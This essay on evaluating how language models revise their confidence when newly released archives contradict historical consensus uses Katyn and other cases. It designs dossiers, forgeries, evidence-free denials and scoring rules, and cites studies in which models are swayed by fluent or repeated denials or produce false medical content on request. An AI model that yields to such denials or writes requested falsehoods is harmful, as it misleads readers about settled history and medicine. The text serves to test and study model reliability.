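Scoring a model against today's scholarship doesn't show how it would respond if new files contradicted that scholarship. To find out, testers need to measure how confident the model is before a release, how far its confidence moves once it has the new documents, and whether its confidence holds when someone denies the finding without offering evidence. They need all three measurements on the same model, because a model that simply follows the last thing in its prompt would handle every archival release well but would also give in to every denier.

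Changes in confidence are easier to compare as odds. Suppose a telegram raises one model's credence that a minister ordered a massacre from 0.30 to 0.90, and another's from 0.90 to 0.99. Dividing the new odds by the old gives 21 for the first model and 11 for the second, so the two gave the telegram fairly similar weight, even though one credence rose by 60 points and the other by 9. These figures are the likelihood ratios implied by the models' answers. A denial without evidence should have a ratio close to 1. If such a denial lowers a model's credence from 0.98 to 0.90, a drop of only 8 points, the model has treated the denial as more than five times as likely if the finding is false as if it is true.

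### Why asking about Katyn measures memory

If someone asks a current model who shot the Polish officers at Katyn, it will very probably name the NKVD, because its training text contains the Soviet admission and the execution order. That answer doesn't show what the model would have concluded from the evidence of 1944.

Harder questions don't solve this problem. *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* draws on a databank compiled by history experts and research assistants, with 36,000 data points on 600 societies from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. For each question, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page, the model must say whether a characteristic of a society was present, inferred present, inferred absent or absent. Seven models had a balanced accuracy of 33.6 to 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

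The four options separate direct evidence from inference, which most knowledge tests don't attempt. But the answer key reflects what experts think now, and the models receive no new documents that might change their answers, so even a model with a perfect score might have accepted the Burdenko report.

Testers also can't rely on telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1944. *OracleProto* (2026) cites two studies in which giving a model a past date, or telling it to ignore what happened later, did not reliably restore its earlier state of knowledge. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), up to 20 percent of some models' texts contained disclaimers that nobody at the time would have written, such as "I am not familiar with *x* as of 1914."

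### Questioning a model whose text stops early

A time-locked model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. Its training text therefore excludes any later archive release, unless its developers included later text by mistake. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one with 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. Researchers at the University of Zurich have built a family of smaller models, Ranke-4B, with 4 billion parameters and 80 billion tokens of training text. A summary on daily.dev lists versions whose training text ends in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946.

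Testers choose an event that happened before the model's training cutoff but whose files opened after it. They check whether the model's answers show any knowledge of the release, then measure the probability it assigns to the accepted account. Next they put the released documents into the prompt and measure again. In separate runs, they replace the documents with a denial of the account that offers no evidence.

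The origins of the First World War would be a good test topic for talkie because *Die Grosse Politik* appeared before its cutoff, while the original German files became available only later. Testers could ask how likely it is that the editors printed everything important, then supply the Kaiser's missing notes and Friedrich Thimme's letter admitting to a cut made for political reasons. They could also check whether the model becomes less confident only about claims that depend on those volumes.

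Later information can leak into a model's training data. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could describe Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. These leaks could spoil this test, because the Second World War led some historians to blame German leaders for the First. Running the same questions on the 1929 version of Ranke-4B would help, provided its leaks are different.

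Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) measured such leaks in *A Language Model from 1913*, while building their own time-locked model. They asked the conversational version of talkie about 1,025 events from after 1930. Its answers showed real knowledge of 0.9 percent of the events, and it gave the right year for none of those. Answers from their own model, whose training text should have ended in 1913, showed knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to library records that date a journal by the year it began, which let later volumes through the filter. Leaks this rare hardly affect an average over a thousand events, but one leak is enough to invalidate a test about a single massacre.

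The models' poor recall of events from their own period may be a bigger obstacle. The conversational version of talkie gave both the right year and correct details for only 34.5 percent of 719 events before its cutoff. The raw version, from before its developers trained it to converse, did so for 2.9 percent. Testers who choose the conversational version for its better recall also have to accept some influence from modern models, because the developers used modern Claude models to judge its answers and to converse with it during the later training.

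Testers can partly avoid that choice by measuring probabilities instead of asking for an essay. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained only on historical text did best when scored by the probabilities they assigned to different answers, though they couldn't compete with commercial models in free writing. A tester could compare the probabilities that the raw model assigns to two sentences, one saying that the Russians shot the prisoners and the other that the Germans did. If the first is three times as probable, the model's credence in Soviet guilt is 0.75, assuming nobody else could have done it. Repeating the comparison for an invented massacre would show whether the model simply assigns a higher probability to one nationality in such sentences.

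### What a 1946 model could show about Katyn

The training text for the 1946 version of Ranke-4B should include Berlin's announcement, Moscow's reply and the Burdenko report. It should not include O'Malley's despatch or Van Vliet's report, which their governments kept secret. Whether it includes the Nuremberg judgment depends on the month the text ends.

A model's first answer would be hard to interpret alone. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, had a similar problem when they asked models about past economic growth and gave them only a date. Some of the models could not have known the outcomes because their training text stopped too early. They still scored up to 0.64, where random guessing gives 0.5, apparently from general impressions of dates and eras. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that testers should compare a model's answers with those of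 a model that has no memory of the outcome, using the same questions.

Ranke-4B allows such a comparison because the training data for its 1939 version ends before the crime. Testers could tell the 1939 and 1946 versions that Polish officers had been found shot in a forest controlled first by the Soviets and then by the Germans, and ask each how likely it was that the Soviets were guilty. The 1939 version's estimate would reflect only what it had learned about the two governments. If the 1946 version's estimate were much lower, wartime reporting would be a likely cause.

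The testers would next add the evidence about the prisoners' letters, and then Beria's proposal to shoot the prisoners. The proposal dates from March 1940, so its language and institutions would be familiar to a 1946 model. In a good result, the model's credence would rise substantially after each addition. A low starting credence would not in itself be a failure, because it could be a reasonable response to what the Allied press had printed.

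Asking a model with a 1946 cutoff about Katyn would mainly test deference to governments and newspapers, because historians had hardly begun to study the massacre. Korea and the Gulf of Tonkin require later cutoffs, since those events hadn't happened yet. Luo and colleagues mention several model families with yearly cutoffs between 2000 and 2024, the largest with 4 billion parameters, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes teaching such models to follow instructions without using later text. A model with a 2004 cutoff could answer questions about the Gulf of Tonkin and then read the intercepts that the NSA released in 2005. Most historians already doubted that the second attack happened, so the model should become slightly more confident in their view.

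### Giving a current model a disguised dossier

The time-locked models are far weaker than the assistants people use today. Testing a current model instead requires giving it the evidence that was available at some past date, with the names changed, and then the documents that came out afterward.

1. Historians list claims on which their profession agreed at that date, without choosing them for what happened later.
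2. For each claim, they collect what a careful outsider could have read at the time, including the official account and a note of which records were closed.
3. They change names, places and dates, and check whether the models still recognize the event.
4. Each model reads the dossier and gives a credence for every claim.
5. In a new conversation, the model reads the same dossier with the released documents added, and gives its credences again.
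6. In further conversations, the released documents give way to a forgery or a denial.

The new conversations matter because a model might otherwise keep its first number to stay consistent. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) also used separate requests. It asked models how probable up to 240 everyday conclusions were, before and after adding one sentence that strengthened or weakened each conclusion. The average answer moved in the right direction in all fifteen setups, by 16 to 29 points. In thirteen of them, it moved less when the added sentence began "Someone said that" instead of presenting the information as something learned. A historian's summary of a telegram is also secondhand, so testers should give some models the summary and others the telegram.

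The hardest step is disguising the cases so that models don't recognize them. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of predictions about changes inside organizations, replaced names and shifted dates by whole years chosen to keep the weekdays right. At least one model still identified the source of 37 of the 38 candidate changes. Because a model can recognize a case without knowing how it turned out, the researchers then asked the models about the outcomes, with placebo questions mixed in. They excluded 29 pairings of a model and a change because the model seemed to know the outcome.

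Models often recognize disguised material in other tests too. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), commercial models read news with the names removed and chose the right company from four options 62 to 74 percent of the time, against a baseline of 28 percent. Recognition doesn't always affect the answers. When *SocietyBench* (2026) restored the real names and dates to its disguised events, the models' calibration score changed by only 1.0 point on average. But a model that recognizes Katyn also knows the answer, and it could easily recognize Katyn without the name because few other events involve thousands of captured officers killed in a forest.

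A second dossier with the opposite answer would expose models that answer from memory. It would contain the same kinds of documents, but the prisoners' letters would keep arriving until the second army took over the region, and the released file would show that this army shot the prisoners. A model that used the evidence would change its answer, while one that merely recognized Katyn would tend to blame the same side in both versions.

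Disguise also removes information that a historian would legitimately use. People in 1943 had good reason to distrust Goebbels, and a dossier that calls him "the minister of a northern state" leaves out that reason unless it describes his record. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) suggests a way to detect this. Hindsight can help a model only with events from before its cutoff, so if disguise also makes the model's answers worse on later events, it has removed something useful. Historians could run that check with files that opened after the model's training ended.

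Even the choice of question can reveal the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that questions written after an event are often so specific that nobody would have asked them beforehand. "Did the ally secretly approve the invasion?" is an example. It would be safer to base the questions on the old books and ask them in every dossier about a war, including those where the ally did nothing.

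Testers also need to vary the order of the documents. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that models acting as jurors became much less likely to convict when weak evidence followed strong evidence, although the order alone should make no difference. If the released telegram always came last, testers couldn't tell whether a model had responded to its contents or to its position.

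### What tests in medicine and publishing have found

No published study appears to have used either method on newly opened archives. The closest parallels are in medicine, partly because doctors publish dated, graded conclusions that researchers can compare.

Medicine also has a count of how often reviewed conclusions change, which history lacks. Experts had reviewed 1,535 medical questions more than once, and the verdict had changed on 512 of them, about a third. Vladika and colleagues tested models on those 512. Many of the changes were from "not enough information" to a firm answer, which is more like settling an open question than overturning a consensus. The count shows how to get a rate from a list of claims chosen without regard to the outcome, though the medical rate can't be applied to history.

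Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) come closest to the dossier method in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. They collected 1,709 changes to recommendations in clinical guidelines and tested models with no guideline text, with only the old recommendation, and with the old recommendation plus evidence from the new guideline. Given the new evidence, the best of fourteen models, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified the change in 98.0 percent of cases but fully incorporated it into its advice in only 77.9 percent.

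The gap was wider for Qwen3-4B, a small model that the team studied in detail. When a new recommendation replaced an old one, the model recognized 94.5 percent of the replacements but fully incorporated only 41.1 percent. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced leftovers from the old guideline but did not noticeably improve full incorporation. Two clinicians who judged 300 answers found a similar gap. They considered 144 of the answers incomplete, but only 61 of those were clinically incorrect.

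A historical test that asks only for a number could miss overturned claims that the model still repeats. Testers should also ask for a short narrative and have historians mark any such claims that appear in it.

Models may also be bad at stating how strong the evidence is. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open models to grade the support for medical claims on a four-level scale. Some of the claims described 395 once-standard practices that trials later overturned, so a claim could look well supported and still be false. The models' stated grades were no better than chance. Their internal activity predicted the strength of the evidence better, though mostly through the wording of the claims. The change in a model's credence when a document is added or removed is probably a better guide to the weight the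 model gives that document than the model's own description.

Retractions are another kind of reversal. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted well before the models' training ended. In 82 to 88 percent of cases, the models answered that the paper had not been retracted. They often explained that the abstract gave no sign of a retraction, but almost no abstract written before a retraction would.

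The training text may be part of the cause. Gracia (2026) estimates in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* that one large collection of scientific papers contains about 12,200 retracted ones, and that the collection never mentions the retraction for 79 percent of them. Gracia also showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages, mostly from European law. Without labels, the models picked the corrected version 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance. With dates and a label marking the correction, the four larger models picked it 99 to 100 percent of the time.

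Labels could spoil a historical test of models that search. A model that trusts anything marked "newly declassified" would correctly accept the Politburo's order on Katyn, but it would also wrongly accept the Smersh reports that the FSB released in 2024. Testers should therefore put the same label on strong and weak documents.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two other experiments, with seemingly conflicting results, on documents that contradict what a model learned in training. In one, researchers swapped a wrong name into a passage, and models ignored the passage about 47 percent of the time. In the other, the contradicting passages were fluently written, and models changed their answers about 96 percent of the time. So a smooth essay denying a massacre could influence a model more than a clumsy translation of the order to carry it out. In at least some versions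 of the dossier, the essay and the order should be similar in length and style.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested separately whether models can identify the better source and whether they act on that knowledge. Its 500 invented scenarios included pairs of sources that disagreed, one of which had been right more often in the past. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B could both identify the better source almost every time. Swapping the two sources' records completely reversed GPT-6 Sol's choices but did not change Qwen's at all. Whether reports came from independent evidence shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. A model like GPT-6 Sol might therefore give far too much weight to ten books based on one file, so a test should measure sensitivity to independence separately.

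*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) offers some evidence that capability helps, finding that larger models change their credences more closely in line with probability theory. But even a model that updates correctly from a document can be wrong to trust it.

### Controls

Many of the claims in the test should be ones that new files confirmed. Otherwise a model could do well by losing confidence whenever an archive opens. Western historians' view of who was responsible for Katyn would be a good example, because the Soviet files supported it. Thelwall used this kind of control when he also asked models about 34,070 papers that had not been retracted. When the models had the full text, they wrongly described a paper as retracted only 55 times. Without this control, he could not have told whether the retractions they did report reflected knowledge or general suspicion.

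Forged documents test whether a model examines what it reads. The forgery should contain a mistake that a reader could find by checking the document against the rest of the dossier, as Josef Henke found the mistake about the general's anniversary in the Hitler diaries. If a genuine order raises a model's credence from 0.30 to 0.85 and a forged one raises it from 0.30 to 0.80, the model has hardly distinguished them, even if its answer to the genuine order looks excellent.

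In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) found almost exactly this weakness. They showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number. One source sometimes supported its figure with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too narrow for the number of customers surveyed. When the researchers asked about that claim alone, the models nearly always caught the narrow margin, though they often missed subtler impossibilities. In the discussion, however, impossible statistics increased the source's influence about 74 percent as much as valid ones would have. Even giving the models a list of the exact checks to make didn't help them distinguish impossible statistics from valid ones, since the models that became more suspicious of the impossible ones also trusted the valid ones less.

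A historical test should ask the model about each document twice, once alone and once inside the dossier. If the model detects a forgery only when it stands alone, it can recognize the forgery but doesn't apply that skill when reading the dossier. Some versions of the test should warn that some documents may be false and others should not, to show whether the warning makes the model more careful or makes it distrust every document.

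The denials used in the test need to look respectable. One might be an essay with footnotes and measured language that calls the execution order a forgery without offering new evidence or naming any flaw in the order. The number of arguments should vary, because *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) found that on general knowledge, a large volume of superficially plausible arguments persuaded GPT-4o better than an appeal to authority. Repetition should be tested separately, because *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which several paraphrases of one argument outweighed distinct arguments. Ten versions of the same denial should lower the model's credence only slightly more than one does.

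Testers should ask for the model's credence after the denial, not for an essay defending the denial. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports that models don't reliably resist requests for false medical content, even when they have the knowledge to recognize it as false. An essay written on request would be poor evidence of the model's own view, as were the answers that Ortu and colleagues got to slanted requests.

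Each denialist essay needs a counterpart of the same style and length, drawn from real minority scholarship. The counterpart would make specific claims that a reader can check against the dossier, as Edwin Moïse did when he argued that an intercept described the wrong battle. A model that dismissed both essays would pass the denial test but fail to recognize scholarship like Moïse's.

### Who sets the answers

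Historians should write the answers, and at least some of them must have read the files. The medical studies relied heavily on AI for this. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5 to extract the guideline changes, verify them and then grade most of the answers, although clinicians and a second model checked part of its work. Relying on AI this way is risky in history, because the grader may have learned the same official account as the model it grades.

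A panel from several countries could work out its answers before seeing a model's. It should set one answer for the old evidence and another for the old and new evidence together, so that a model doesn't lose points for missing what was in a closed file. Claims about events, responsibility and motives need separate scores. For the Korean War, a panel's answers might look like this (the numbers are only illustrative).

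| Claim | Type | Reasonable credence on the evidence of 1985 | With the Soviet files |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea launched the invasion | Event | 0.95 or higher | 0.98 or higher |
| Stalin approved it beforehand | Responsibility | 0.65 to 0.90 | 0.97 or higher |
| Stalin approved it because he expected the Americans to stay out | Motive | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.85 |

The ranges matter most for claims about motives, where a single correct number would be false precision. If the panel can't agree on a range narrower than 0.2 to 0.8, it is better to leave the claim out of the main score. The panel should also date its answers and list the records still closed, because another release could overturn the answer key.

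### Why the mix of claims decides the winner

The usual way to score stated probabilities is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between each probability and what turned out to be true:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p − o)².

N is the number of claims, p is the model's credence in a claim before the release, and o is 0 if the new files overturned the claim and 1 if they did not. Lower scores are better. A model that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25.

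A confident model might give every consensus claim a credence of 0.95, while a cautious one gives every claim 0.80. The confident model's squared error is 0.05², or 0.0025, for each claim that survives and 0.95², or 0.9025, for each claim that is overturned. The cautious model's squared errors are 0.04 and 0.64. If 2 of 10 claims are overturned, the confident model's average squared error is (8 × 0.0025 + 2 × 0.9025) ÷ 10, or 0.183, and the cautious model's is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10, or 0.160.

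| Claims that fall | Always 0.95 | Always 0.80 | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.183 | 0.160 | Cautious |
| 1 of 20 | 0.048 | 0.070 | Confident |

Neither model's knowledge of history changes between the two rows. The cautious model outscores the confident one only when more than one claim in eight is overturned. A test made up of famous reversals would therefore reward a model for doubting everything, and training models to do well on it would make them hedge even about well-established events such as the Katyn massacre. Since nobody knows how often archives overturn a consensus, testers should publish scores for several possible rates instead of picking one.

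Small tests make this worse. If only 1 of the 10 claims had been overturned, the confident model would have won, 0.093 to 0.100, so a single claim decides the ranking. Even if only 5 percent of such claims are ever overturned, a test with ten independent claims has about a 9 percent chance of including two or more that are. A serious test would need hundreds of claims, which would take historians a great deal of work. It would also need enough claims of each type, because a rate that suits claims about who gave an order is probably much too high for claims about which army attacked.

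A model that can tell weak claims from strong ones depends less on the rate at which claims fall. Suppose it gives 0.98 to the claims that survive and only 0.50 to those that fall, perhaps because the weak ones all trace back to one ministry's selection of documents. It scores 0.050 when 2 of 10 fall and 0.013 when 1 of 20 does, beating both other models each time. Testers can measure this ability by subtracting the model's average credence in the fallen claims from its average credence in the survivors. The difference is 0.48 for this model and zero for any model that gives every claim the same number.
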